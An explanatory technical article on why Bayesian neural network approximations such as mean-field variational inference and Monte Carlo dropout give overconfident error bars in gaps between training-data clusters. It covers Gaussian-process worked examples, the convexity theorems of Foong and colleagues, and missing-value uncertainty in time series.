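# Why models are overconfident between clusters of training data, and on missing or ambiguous inputs in time series

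## What a model should report between clusters of data

Many machine-learning models attach a measure of uncertainty to each prediction, such as an error bar or a probability for every possible outcome. People use these measures to decide whether to act on a prediction or collect more data first. But many models report far too little uncertainty for inputs between clusters of training data.

Suppose a model learns a curve from examples whose inputs all lie near −1 or +1, and is then used to predict the value at 0. The examples don't show whether the curve runs straight across the middle or rises and falls on the way. The error bars should therefore be wider at 0 than near the data, but several popular methods make them about the same width in both places. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) showed this in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, using a small neural network and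 noisy samples of a sine wave from two separate input ranges. A fast, widely used method gave similar error bars over the data and in the gap, while a slower, more exact method gave wider ones in the gap.

The region around 0 is a *gap*, which is a region of input space that contains no training data but lies between clusters of it. A model has *in-between uncertainty* if its predictive uncertainty is higher in a gap than at the clusters on either side.

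### The parts of predictive uncertainty

A model's *predictive distribution* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible outcomes for one input. The spread of that distribution has at least two sources. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from not knowing which function generated the data. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is the spread in the outcome that would remain for someone who knew the generating function and the full input. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, separate the two with the law of total variance:

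$$\operatorname{Var}(y_*\mid x_*,\mathcal D)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_{\theta}\big[\operatorname{Var}(y_*\mid x_*,\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{\theta}\big(\mathbb E[y_*\mid x_*,\theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here $x_*$ is the new input, $y_*$ its unknown outcome, $\mathcal D$ the training data and $\theta$ one candidate function. The outer average and outer variance weight each candidate by its probability given the data. Suppose two functions are equally likely given the data, one predicting 1 at $x_*$ and the other 3, each with noise of variance 0.25. The aleatoric term is then 0.25, the epistemic term is 1, and the total is 1.25. When a model is overconfident in a gap, the epistemic term is usually too small because the candidates agree at an input where the data don't support that agreement.

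The decomposition is exact, but it summarises uncertainty only through variances, as *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out. An *ambiguous input*, meaning a fully observed input compatible with two or more distinct outcomes, can have the same variance as an input with a single broad range of outcomes.

Researchers also use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" inconsistently. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) found that "epistemic" is used for several different mathematical quantities. They also object to the common assumption that epistemic uncertainty must rise with distance from the training data. The law of total variance does not make the epistemic term grow in the gaps between clusters. Whether it grows there depends on which candidate functions the model allows and how it weights them.

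The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty also depends on the model. Haußmann and colleagues observe that a die roll looks random to a model that ignores the details of the throw, though enough microscopic information would determine the result. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, points out that in practice, measuring an additional feature can reduce uncertainty that had seemed irreducible.

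That is a good reason to give a separate name to what happens when a measurement is absent. *Missing-value uncertainty* is the spread in the prediction over the values that an unobserved part of the input could take. If a thermometer fails, the patient still has a definite temperature, so the resulting uncertainty is not chance in the outcome. Nor would data from more patients reveal that one reading. Zaffran, Josse and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates*, describe such inputs with a *mask*, the record of which values are missing, and work out the variance for a linear model with Gaussian inputs. With a single missing input $x_{\text{mis}}$, their formula reduces to

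$$\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x_{\text{obs}})=\beta^2\,\operatorname{Var}(x_{\text{mis}}\mid x_{\text{obs}})+\sigma_\varepsilon^2$$

where $\beta$ is the effect of the missing input on the outcome and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the noise. The first term is missing-value uncertainty and the second is aleatoric. There is no epistemic term because the formula takes $\beta$ as known. The missing-value term disappears if the input has no effect, or if the observed inputs determine it. It also disappears, wrongly, when someone fills in the average and treats it as a measurement, a bias that *Model-Agnostic Dynamic Feature Selection with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) derives for this kind of *imputation*, the practice of replacing a missing value with an estimate.

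### Bayesian networks, sampling and Gaussian processes

A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting. Its designer chooses a *prior*, the distribution over weights before any data, and Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give the *posterior*. The network averages its predictions over the posterior, so weight settings that fit the data equally well but give different predictions at some input produce epistemic uncertainty there.

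The posterior of a realistic network has no closed formula, but *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* can draw samples from it. The method treats the weights as the position of a particle and simulates its motion over a landscape where more probable settings lie lower. With enough samples the result approaches the exact posterior, but each simulated path requires several passes over the whole dataset. Researchers therefore use it mainly on small problems, as a reference for checking faster approximations.

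A *Gaussian process* defines a distribution over functions directly, without using weights. Its designer chooses a *kernel*, a function that sets how strongly the values at any two inputs vary together, and an exact formula then gives the uncertainty at a new input. With suitably scaled priors, a Bayesian neural network approaches a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide.

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, used both references on a problem much like the one with −1 and +1. They placed two clusters of points on either side of the origin in a two-dimensional input space and fitted networks with one hidden layer of 50 units. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the infinite-width Gaussian process gave almost identical results, with much more uncertainty near the origin than near the data. Two methods that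 need less computation gave error bars as narrow between the clusters as at them. These were *mean-field variational inference*, which approximates the posterior by a distribution in which the weights are independent, and *Monte Carlo dropout*, which randomly switches off units at prediction time and measures the spread of the predictions. Because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo produced in-between uncertainty with the same kind of network, the narrow error bars came from the approximations and not from the model.

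### A worked example with two observations

How much uncertainty should a model report at 0? A Gaussian process gives an exact answer, and the case is small enough to work by hand. Take one observation at −1 and one at +1, both free of noise, and a prior variance of 1, so that before any data the function's value at every input has variance 1. The kernel is the squared exponential,

$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

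The *length scale* $\ell$ is roughly the distance one has to move along the input axis before the function can change significantly. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, give the variance at a new input in their chapter *Regression*:

$$\mathbb V[f(x_*)]=k(x_*,x_*)-k_*^{\top}K^{-1}k_*$$

The first term is the prior variance, and the second is how much the observations reduce it. Here $k_*$ lists the covariances between the new input and each observation, and $K$ holds the covariances among the observations.

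At $x_*=0$ each observation is at distance 1, so both entries of $k_*$ equal $a=\exp(-1/(2\ell^2))$. The two observations are at distance 2 from each other, which gives a covariance of $\exp(-4/(2\ell^2))=a^4$. So $K$ has ones on its diagonal and $a^4$ off it. Multiplying $k_*=(a,a)$ by this matrix only scales it by $1+a^4$, and multiplying by the inverse divides it by the same number. The reduction is therefore $2a^2/(1+a^4)$, and

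$$\mathbb V[f(0)]=1-\frac{2a^2}{1+a^4}$$

| Length scale | Covariance of f(0) with each observation, $a$ | Covariance between the observations, $a^4$ | Variance at 0 | Standard deviation at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.0003 | 0.963 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.135 | 0.352 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.882 | 0.607 | 0.030 | 0.17 |

The two observations remove less than 4 per cent of the prior variance at 0 with a length scale of 0.5, and 97 per cent with a length scale of 2. The variance at −1 and +1 is zero in every row, so all three models have in-between uncertainty, but its size differs by a factor of more than thirty between the first and last rows. All of it is epistemic, because the observations carry no noise. Noise-free data also occur in practice, for instance from deterministic simulations. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which covers fast substitutes for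 computer-aided engineering simulations, warns that a "noise" term fitted to such data measures the substitute's own remaining errors, not physical randomness.

Each row is the correct answer under its own assumption about how fast the function varies, so an error bar in a gap can be too narrow only relative to some such assumption. If functions vary with a length scale of 0.5 but the model assumes 2, its nominal 95 per cent interval at 0 contains the true value only about 24 per cent of the time. If the two length scales are swapped, the interval contains the true value about 99 per cent of the time and is wider than it needs to be. Under a still stronger assumption, that the function is a straight line, two noise-free observations determine it and the correct variance at 0 is zero.

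Data can help to choose the length scale, but only to a limited extent. Rasmussen and Williams note that the observed values do not appear in the variance formula, so they can affect the error bars only through the choice of kernel and noise level. In one demonstration, they generated points with a length scale of 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, then refitted them with other length scales. With a length scale of 0.3, the estimated noise fell almost to zero and the error bars grew rapidly away from the points. With a length scale of 3, the noise estimate rose to 0.89 and most of the variation was treated as noise. The marginal likelihood, a score for how probable the data are under each setting, clearly favoured the true values. But that score is computed from points inside the clusters. The squared-exponential kernel applies the same length scale in the gap, under the assumption that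 the function varies at the same rate everywhere, and this cannot be checked using observations from the clusters.

Neural networks make similar assumptions through the prior on their weights, but these are harder to see. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) shows, in a regression on stellar spectra, that uncertainty due to the weights grows with the prior variance and shrinks with more data, while measurement noise does neither. A prior that looks harmless can imply absurd functions. Foong and colleagues calculated that, in a network with four hidden layers of 50 units, giving every weight a standard normal prior makes the standard deviation of the output at the origin about 1,000, for data scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. They therefore used narrower priors, and they judged each approximation against exact or near-exact inference under the same prior.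 This comparison gives "overconfident" a definite meaning even when nobody knows the true function.

### Where the error does harm, and why ordinary tests miss it

In active learning, a model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next, so if its error bars are falsely narrow in a gap between clusters, people won't label points there. Foong and colleagues tested this on Naval, a dataset of 11,934 points with 14 input dimensions that fall into clusters. Each method started from five random points and then added, 50 times over, the point with the highest predictive variance. For the Gaussian process that corresponds to a one-layer network, this selection reduced the test error to 0.04, against 0.12 for points chosen at random. For mean-field variational inference in a one-layer network, the error was 0.94, against 0.15 for random choice. That is only slightly better than always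 predicting zero, which would score about 1 on this data. The method had picked no points from many clusters, including all those closest to the centre of the data.

Bayesian optimisation runs the same risk. It looks for the best settings when each test takes a lot of time or compute, as in training a large network, by trying settings where a model's prediction is promising or its uncertainty is high. If the best setting lies in a gap where the model predicts a mediocre result with little uncertainty, the search may never try it. Forecasts in time and space also run this risk, because people often want values at places or moments between the measured ones.

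The usual way of testing a model does not reveal the fault. Practitioners set aside a random sample of the data, train the model on the rest and score its predictions on the sample. Two common scores are *coverage*, the share of cases in which the true outcome falls inside the predicted interval, and *negative log-likelihood*, which penalises a model for giving low probability to what happened. But a random sample comes from the same clusters as the training data, so the test set has no points in the gap and neither score measures the model's predictions there. Even a few such points would have little effect. If 1 per cent of test points lay in a gap and the intervals missed every one of them, coverage of 95 per cent elsewhere would still give 94 per cent overall. Foong and colleagues found that mean-field variational inference did well on standard regression benchmarks with random splits,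 and that its failures appeared only on test sets cut from the middle of the data.

Recalibration on a random sample does not solve the problem either. Conformal prediction, for example, uses held-out data to adjust intervals so that they have a guaranteed coverage. Haußmann and colleagues stress that this guarantee is an average over inputs from the same distribution as the held-out data. It does not ensure coverage for any particular input or in regions that those data do not reach.

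### Two kinds of gap in a time series

A forecasting model usually takes a window of recent values. If its training windows come only from calm markets and crashes, a moderately turbulent window falls in the gap between them, as 0 does between −1 and +1. A time series can also have gaps in time, when a sensor fails or a nurse takes readings hours apart. *A Survey on Principles, Models and Methods for Learning from Irregularly Sampled Time Series* (Shukla and Marlin, 2020) describes such data in fields from astronomy to health records.

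If a model's only input is time, a long pause between observations is a gap in input space, and the worked example applies with −1 and +1 as the observation times. If a model takes windows of the series as input, the pause leaves part of the input unobserved. The prediction then has missing-value uncertainty, even if the training data contain thousands of complete windows close to the true window.

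## Why independent random weights cannot widen error bars in a gap

Mean-field variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout both replace the posterior over a network's weights with a simpler distribution that is easy to sample. In both, the weights that connect different hidden units to the output vary independently. In a network with one hidden layer, this independence prevents the error bars from being narrow at two clusters of training data and much wider between them, at least in the cases set out below. The argument mainly uses the formula for the variance of a sum.

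### Mean-field variational inference

Variational inference approximates the posterior $p(w\mid\mathcal D)$ over the weights $w$ with the closest member of a chosen family of distributions $q(w)$. The closest member is the one that minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log q(w)-\log p(w\mid\mathcal D)$ over weights drawn from $q$. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and large when $q$ gives substantial probability to weight settings that the posterior almost excludes.

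Nobody can compute this divergence directly, because the posterior has no closed formula. But the following identity holds for every $q$:

$$\log p(\mathcal D)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal D\mid w)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)}_{\text{evidence lower bound}}+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w\mid\mathcal D)\big)$$

The left-hand side, the log evidence, does not depend on $q$, so raising the evidence lower bound reduces the divergence of $q$ from the posterior by the same amount. The bound contains only quantities we can estimate. The bound is high when networks sampled from $q$ fit the data well and $q$ stays close to the prior $p(w)$.

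In the mean-field version, each weight has its own distribution, usually a Gaussian with its own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $q$ is the product of these. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) gave a practical way to train such a network. At each step, the algorithm draws a standard normal number $\varepsilon$ for every weight and sets the weight to $\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$. It then runs the network, estimates the objective, and adjusts every $\mu$ and $\sigma$ along the gradient. To make a prediction, one draws many sets of weights from the trained $q$, runs the network once with each, and measures the spread of the outputs.

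Treating weights as independent is attractive because their distribution then takes far fewer numbers to describe. A network with one input, 50 hidden units and one output has 151 weights and biases, so the mean-field Gaussian needs 302 numbers. A full-covariance Gaussian, which also includes how every pair of weights varies together, needs 11,627. One aim of Blundell and colleagues' method was to express uncertainty in regions with little or no data.

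### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout was originally a technique for reducing overfitting. At each training step, it sets the output of each unit in the chosen layers to zero with probability $p$. Training minimises the average prediction error plus a penalty on the squared weights. Practitioners normally stop dropping units once training ends.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed continuing to use dropout when the network makes predictions. They run the same input through the network many times, switching off different units each time. They use the average output as the prediction, and the variance of the outputs, plus a constant for the noise, as the predictive variance. The method works on any network already trained with dropout.

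Their justification was that dropout training approximately maximises an evidence lower bound for a particular $q$. In this distribution, each unit has one random switch that multiplies all of its outgoing weights by 0 or 1, and the switches of different units are independent. A weight with trained value $m$ then has variance $p(1-p)m^2$. Its spread therefore depends on its size: at a dropout probability of 0.05, the standard deviation is about 22 per cent of $m$. (The dropout objective is not strictly an evidence lower bound, as Foong and colleagues point out, but this makes no difference to the argument about variance.)

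### Why the variance cannot peak in the gap

Take a network with one hidden layer and one output:

$$f(x)=b+\sum_i w_i\,\psi\big(a_i(x)\big),\qquad a_i(x)=u_ix+v_i,\qquad \psi(a)=\max(0,a)$$

The function $\psi$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It is zero for negative arguments and rises in a straight line for positive ones. Suppose for now that the first-layer weights $u_i$ and $v_i$ are fixed, and that the output bias $b$ and the output weights $w_i$ are random and independent. The variance of a sum of independent terms is the sum of their variances, so

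$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x)]=\operatorname{Var}[b]+\sum_i\operatorname{Var}[w_i]\,\psi\big(a_i(x)\big)^2$$

Each squared activation is zero on one side of a threshold and a rising parabola on the other. This curve is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it. A sum of convex curves with non-negative coefficients is also convex, so the variance at a point between two clusters cannot exceed the larger of the variances at the clusters. At the midpoint, it cannot exceed their average.

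Looking at a single unit leads to the same conclusion. If the unit is active at 0, its activation is a straight line there, and that line rises or stays level in at least one direction. The unit therefore contributes at least as much variance at −1 or at +1 as it does at 0, so no unit can add uncertainty only in the middle.

The derivation does not use the training data, the prior or the Gaussian shape of the distributions. It also holds for inputs with several dimensions, because $a_i$ is still linear in the input. It does require the square of the activation function to be convex. That condition fails for tanh, which flattens out, and for radial basis functions, which are bumps that respond only to nearby inputs. With a Gaussian bump of width 0.3 centred on 0, a random output weight adds only about 0.0015 per cent as much variance at −1 and +1 as at 0. Foong and colleagues mention one published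 plot in which a mean-field network's error bars did widen in a gap, and that network used radial basis units.

If the weights are correlated, the variance formula gains a covariance term, $2\operatorname{Cov}[w_i,w_j]\,\psi(a_i)\psi(a_j)$, for each pair of units. Negative covariances can cancel the variance at the clusters while leaving it unchanged between them.

### An example with two hidden units

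The smallest network that shows this has one unit for positive inputs and one for negative inputs:

$$f(x)=b+w_1\psi(x)+w_2\psi(-x)$$

The values of $f$ at the three points are $f(-1)=b+w_2$, $f(0)=b$ and $f(1)=b+w_1$. If the weights are independent, the variance is $\operatorname{Var}[b]$ at 0, $\operatorname{Var}[b]+\operatorname{Var}[w_2]$ at −1 and $\operatorname{Var}[b]+\operatorname{Var}[w_1]$ at 1. Because variances are non-negative, $f$ cannot be more uncertain at 0 than at either side, whatever variances we choose for the weights.

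Let $b$ be random as before, but set $w_1=w_2=-b$. The function becomes $b(1-|x|)$, a tent shape. It equals 0 at −1 and +1 for every value of $b$, but its height at 0 varies with $b$. The two cases compare as follows when each of the three weights has mean 0 and variance 1.

| Weights | Variance at −1 | Variance at 0 | Variance at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| $w_1=w_2=-b$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

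Each weight taken alone can have exactly the same distribution in both rows. Only the correlations differ, so they alone produce the in-between uncertainty.

Training makes the problem worse. Suppose the data consist of two observations of 0, at −1 and +1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and every weight has a standard normal prior. The exact posterior is then Gaussian and easy to calculate, and so is the best mean-field approximation, using a known result that appears in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026). The approximation has the correct means, but it gives each weight only the variance that would remain if all the other weights were known.

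| Standard deviation of $f$ | At −1 | At 0 | At +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Mean-field approximation | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

If $w_1$ and $w_2$ were known, the two observations would determine $b$ to within about 0.07. This is the error bar at 0, and it is eight times too narrow. The optimiser arrives at it by maximising the evidence lower bound. Giving $b$ its full posterior variance, without letting $w_1$ and $w_2$ compensate, would worsen the fit at both observations and lower the expected log-likelihood by about 33. The distribution of $b$ would be closer to the prior, but this would raise the bound by only about 2.

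Foong and colleagues describe the same difficulty when the first-layer weights are also random. A ReLU network bends where its units switch on. A bend can move within the gap without affecting the fit at the clusters, but only if other weights adjust to compensate, because moving it changes the function beyond it. In samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the bends vary in position, which produces a wide spread of functions in the gap. A mean-field distribution cannot represent the compensating adjustment. In practice the optimiser tends to shut down some hidden units and fit the data with the rest, which limits how many weights need near-zero variance.

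### Too wide at the data, too narrow elsewhere

The table also shows that the mean-field error bars are slightly too wide at the observations. Odgers and colleagues proved that in Bayesian linear regression with the same prior variance for all weights, the mean-field variance averaged over the training inputs is at least as large as the exact variance. This includes any network whose first layer is fixed. The mean-field variance is too small on average, however, when test inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction.

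The two errors are linked, because the ratios of mean-field variance to exact variance along the principal directions of the exact posterior always average 1. In the two-unit example, the ratios are about 0.01, 1.00 and 1.99. The smallest is for the direction that lifts the tent by raising $b$ while lowering $w_1$ and $w_2$ by the same amount.

Multiplying all the variances by one factor therefore cannot repair the approximation. In the example, correcting the error bar at 0 requires a factor of about 67, which would make the error bars at −1 and +1 ten times too wide. Odgers and colleagues looked for the best factor on several real regression datasets, using 500 radial basis functions as features. The best factor was below 1 for ordinary test points and always higher, often above 1, for test points from outside the training distribution.

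This work also shows that mean-field inference, commonly described as overconfident, can be underconfident at the data. When there are very many weights and the data vary in only a few directions, the error bars there can become far too wide. With 1,024 weights and all inputs on a single line, the mean-field predictions were almost indistinguishable from the prior. The error bars were then about right for inputs at right angles to the data, but only because they were wide everywhere. In a small experiment with neural networks, increasing the width from 16 to 512 units also gave substantially wider intervals over the training data. Such a model may not be overconfident in a gap, but its error bars still do not distinguish the gap from the clusters.

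### The two theorems

With random first-layer weights, the variance of a mean-field network no longer has to be convex. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong et al.) proves a somewhat weaker limit for this case, and proves that the variance is convex with dropout.

Theorem 1 concerns a fully connected ReLU network with one hidden layer and an independent Gaussian distribution for every weight and bias. Let $\mathbf r$ be a point on the line segment between $\mathbf p$ and $\mathbf q$, and suppose that one of these conditions holds:

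- the segment contains the origin, and $\mathbf r$ is closer to the origin than both $\mathbf p$ and $\mathbf q$;
- the segment crosses a plane $x_d=0$ at a right angle, where $x_d$ is one coordinate of the input, and $\mathbf r$ is closer to that plane than both $\mathbf p$ and $\mathbf q$.

Then

$$\mathbb V[f(\mathbf r)]\le\mathbb V[f(\mathbf p)]+\mathbb V[f(\mathbf q)]$$

If the standard deviation is the same at both ends, it can be at most $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ times as large at $\mathbf r$, but the exact posterior in the two-unit example is nearly six times as wide in the middle.

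Theorem 2 covers the same architecture with Monte Carlo dropout applied to the hidden units but not to the inputs. In that case $\mathbb V[f(\mathbf x)]$ is convex in $\mathbf x$, so on any line in the input space, the variance between two points never exceeds the larger of the variances at those points.

Theorem 2 follows directly from the derivation above, because the first-layer weights are fixed. To prove Theorem 1, Foong and colleagues split the variance by conditioning on the first-layer weights $\theta_{\text{in}}$:

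$$\mathbb V[f(\mathbf x)]=\mathbb E\big[\mathbb V[f(\mathbf x)\mid\theta_{\text{in}}]\big]+\mathbb V\big[\mathbb E[f(\mathbf x)\mid\theta_{\text{in}}]\big]$$

For any fixed setting of the first layer, the inner variance to the left of the plus sign is convex, and averaging over settings keeps it convex. The other term comes from the randomness of the first layer. Because the hidden units are independent, it equals $\sum_i\mu_i^2\,\mathbb V[\psi(a_i)]$, where $\mu_i$ is the mean of output weight $w_i$.

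These single-unit variances need not be convex, but their shape is restricted. In one dimension, $a_i=u_ix+v_i$ has variance $\sigma_u^2x^2+\sigma_v^2$, because $u_i$ and $v_i$ are independent. This variance is smallest at $x=0$ and symmetric around it, which is why the origin has a special role in the theorem. Foong and colleagues showed that, on one side of the origin, the variance of $\psi(a_i)$ never falls as $x$ moves away from 0 and is at least as high as at the mirror-image point on the other side. Each unit's variance at $\mathbf r$ is therefore at most its variance at $\mathbf p$ or its variance at $\mathbf q$. Adding these bounds over all units gives the sum in the theorem.

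A more general version allows the output weights to have any finite-variance distribution, not just a Gaussian, provided the weights leaving different units are independent once the first layer is known. The restriction therefore applies to every method that approximates the posterior by independent Gaussians, and a better optimiser or a different prior does not remove it.

To check this numerically, Foong and colleagues trained networks with 50 hidden units to match a target variance curve with a peak in the gap, instead of maximizing the evidence lower bound. Both kinds of network gave too little variance near the origin and too much away from it, and the dropout variance was almost constant.

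### What the theorems leave open

Theorem 1 depends on where the origin lies. Practitioners usually shift their inputs to have a mean of zero, so two equally large clusters end up at equal distances on opposite sides of the origin, and the theorem covers the whole gap. But suppose nine-tenths of the points lie in one cluster and the other is 2 units away. After centring, the clusters are at −0.2 and 1.8. The theorem then applies only between −0.2 and 0.2, a fifth of the gap.

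The theorem also does not cover most lines in a space with several dimensions. Foong and colleagues therefore placed pairs of clusters at random in a five-dimensional space and plotted the error bars along the lines between them. Exact inference in the infinite-width Gaussian process gave wider error bars in the gaps. Mean-field inference and dropout did not, and were often more confident between the clusters than at them. This suggests, but does not prove, that the problem extends well beyond the lines the theorem covers.

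Gal and Ghahramani originally applied dropout before every layer of weights, including the first, so inputs can be dropped too. The variance is then no longer convex, but at the origin it still cannot exceed the largest variance among any set of points that surround the origin.

Both theorems limit the variance in the gap only relative to the variance at its ends. They allow wide error bars in the gap if those at the data are also wide, and they allow error bars to grow outside the clusters. This may help explain why the fault was easy to overlook. In a well-known demonstration, Gal and Ghahramani used dropout to predict atmospheric carbon dioxide beyond the end of the measured record, and the estimated uncertainty there was high. Their networks had four or five hidden layers, so Theorem 2 does not apply to them, but even a convex variance can rise beyond the end of the data.

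The first two theorems apply only to networks with one hidden layer. A third theorem in the same paper shows that two hidden layers remove the restriction in principle, though training may still fail to find a suitable distribution over the weights.

### Evidence that the approximation is at fault

A convex variance can be correct. Exact Bayesian inference also gives one for a straight line with unknown slope and intercept. We can blame the approximation only if we show that the exact posterior of the same network gives wider error bars in the gap.

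The two-cluster experiment described earlier showed this with both Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the infinite-width Gaussian process. Foong and colleagues centred the clusters at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so the line between them passes through the origin and Theorem 1 applies. All the methods used matching priors and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The researchers trained mean-field inference and dropout for 100,000 steps each, and starting the mean-field weights with larger variances made no significant difference. For Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, they drew 250,000 samples after 10,000 warm-up steps.

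The close agreement between the two references matters because they have different sources of error. A finite run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo may miss part of the posterior of the actual 50-unit network, while the Gaussian process needs no sampling but describes a network of infinite width. These errors are unlikely to produce the same curve. Haußmann and colleagues still used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in 2026 as the "gold standard" for judging variational inference and ensembles.

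*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* isolates the effect of correlation more directly by comparing three ReLU networks trained on the noisy sine wave with two separate input ranges. The first network had independent random weights in both layers. The other two had a fixed first layer and random output weights. These output weights were independent in the second network and had their exact posterior, a full-covariance Gaussian, in the third. The variance rose in the gap only in the third network. It was convex in the other two, although no theorem requires this when the first layer is random. The third network had fewer random weights than the first, so the amount of randomness cannot explain the difference.

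The researchers also applied variational inference with a full-covariance Gaussian over all the weights of a tanh network. The error bars widened in the gap, though they were slightly too wide at the data. With a mean-field Gaussian, the same network's error bars did not widen in the gap, even though the convexity argument does not apply to tanh. Both versions maximise the evidence lower bound, so the difference again comes from the family of distributions. David MacKay noted in 1992 that a Gaussian approximation needed full covariance to show more uncertainty away from the data, but did not explain why in detail.

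### Correlated output weights are not always enough

A full-covariance last layer can only combine the features from the earlier layers. If the hidden layer has a single unit, $\psi(x+2)$, the network is a straight line between −1 and +1. Noise-free observations at those two points therefore leave no variance at 0, no matter how the output weights are correlated.

This happens in practice with the *neural linear model*, which trains a network normally and then computes the exact posterior for the last layer only. *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression* (Ober and Rasmussen, 2019) tested several versions on a noisy cubic curve with no data between −2 and 2. When the features came from an ordinary trained network, the model estimated uncertainty in the gap poorly, even worse than the same kind of network without a Bayesian last layer. A version that also treated the noise level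 as unknown, with carefully tuned priors, appeared to do best.

*Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (Thakur, Lorsung et al., 2020) argues that ordinary training gives no reason to learn features that differ in the gap, because such features do not improve the fit to the data and the usual penalty on large weights discourages them. With a strong penalty, functions sampled from the last layer's prior showed no variation in the gap. Without a penalty, one network learned features that varied there, but most networks trained from other random starts did not. The network whose error bars widened in the gap had nearly the same test log-likelihood as the one whose error bars did not.

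## Whether deeper networks escape the limit

The limits proved so far apply only to networks with one hidden layer, and most networks in use have more. Foong and colleagues distinguish two ways an approximation to the posterior can fail. Either the family of weight distributions contains no good approximation, or it contains one that training does not find. Networks with one hidden layer fail in the first way. With a second hidden layer, the family does contain a good approximation, but training often still produces error bars that are far too narrow in the gaps between clusters.

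### A construction with two hidden layers

Foong and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that ReLU networks with two hidden layers and independent Gaussian weights can approximate any continuous mean function and any continuous non-negative variance function at the same time. The approximation can be as close as we like everywhere in a closed, bounded region of input space. The same holds for Monte Carlo dropout if the inputs are never dropped.

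The proof for Gaussian weights uses a network whose second hidden layer has only two units. One carries the mean and the other the variance:

$$f(x)=w_1\,\psi\big(a_1(x)\big)+w_2\,\psi\big(a_2(x)\big)+b$$

All the weights below these two units have very small variances, so $a_1$ and $a_2$ are practically fixed functions of the input. An ordinary network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, so we can choose

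$$a_1(x)\approx g(x)-\min g,\qquad a_2(x)\approx\sqrt{h(x)}$$

Neither function is negative, so the ReLU leaves both unchanged. Suppose $w_1$ has mean 1 and $b$ has mean $\min g$, both with almost no variance, and $w_2$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The mean of $f$ is then approximately $g(x)-\min g+\min g=g(x)$, and its variance is approximately $a_2(x)^2=h(x)$.

The two-unit example from the previous section shows why this works. There the exact posterior had a standard deviation of 0.10 at −1 and +1 and 0.58 at 0, which no choice of independent weights could reproduce. With a second hidden layer, we can feed the same two units into

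$$a_2(x)=0.58-0.48\,\psi(x)-0.48\,\psi(-x)$$

and multiply the result by a standard normal weight $w_2$. This gives exactly those three standard deviations. Only one weight is random, so there are no correlations between weights. But $w_2$ multiplies all three coefficients, so they rise and fall together, just as $b$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ had to in the smaller network. In a network with one hidden layer, each random output weight multiplies a single ReLU, whose square is convex. Here it multiplies a tent.

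The theorem covers the mean and variance at each input separately, but not how values at different inputs vary together. In the example, every sampled function is a multiple of the same tent, so a single noise-free measurement at 0 would remove all the uncertainty between −1 and +1. A model can therefore have the right error bars throughout a gap and still be badly wrong about how much one new observation there would reveal.

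Dropout needs a different construction, because its random switches keep every weight from being almost fixed. Foong and colleagues average enough copies of a subnetwork to make the noise in the average negligible. They then give two units in the second hidden layer the same activation $a$, with output weights of +1 and −1. The means cancel, but the two switches are independent, so the pair contributes a variance of $2p(1-p)a^2$, or $0.095a^2$ at a dropout probability of 0.05.

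If the inputs can be dropped too, as in Gal and Ghahramani's original proposal, the result fails at every depth. A network with a single input loses that input with probability $p$, and its output is then the same everywhere. If the standard deviation is below $\varepsilon$ at two points, the mean predictions there can differ by at most $2\varepsilon\sqrt{2/p}$. With $p=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about 1.26, so the network cannot confidently predict 0 at one cluster and 2 at the other.

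Foong and colleagues checked the theorem numerically by training networks with two hidden layers to match a chosen mean and a variance that peaked in the gap. Both the Gaussian and the dropout networks fitted these targets, whereas networks with one hidden layer had failed to match the variance. In practice, however, the right mean and variance are unknown, so people maximise the evidence lower bound or the dropout objective instead of training networks to match them.

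### What training finds

To measure the result of ordinary training, Foong and colleagues defined the *overconfidence ratio* at an input:

$$\gamma(x)=\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb V_{\mathrm{GP}}[f(x)]}{\mathbb V_q[f(x)]}}$$

The numerator is the variance under exact inference in the Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide network of the same depth, and the denominator is the trained network's variance. A ratio of 1 means the two variances are equal. At a ratio of 10, the network's error bars are ten times too narrow, and if the Gaussian process is right, a nominal 95 per cent interval contains the true function value only about 16 per cent of the time.

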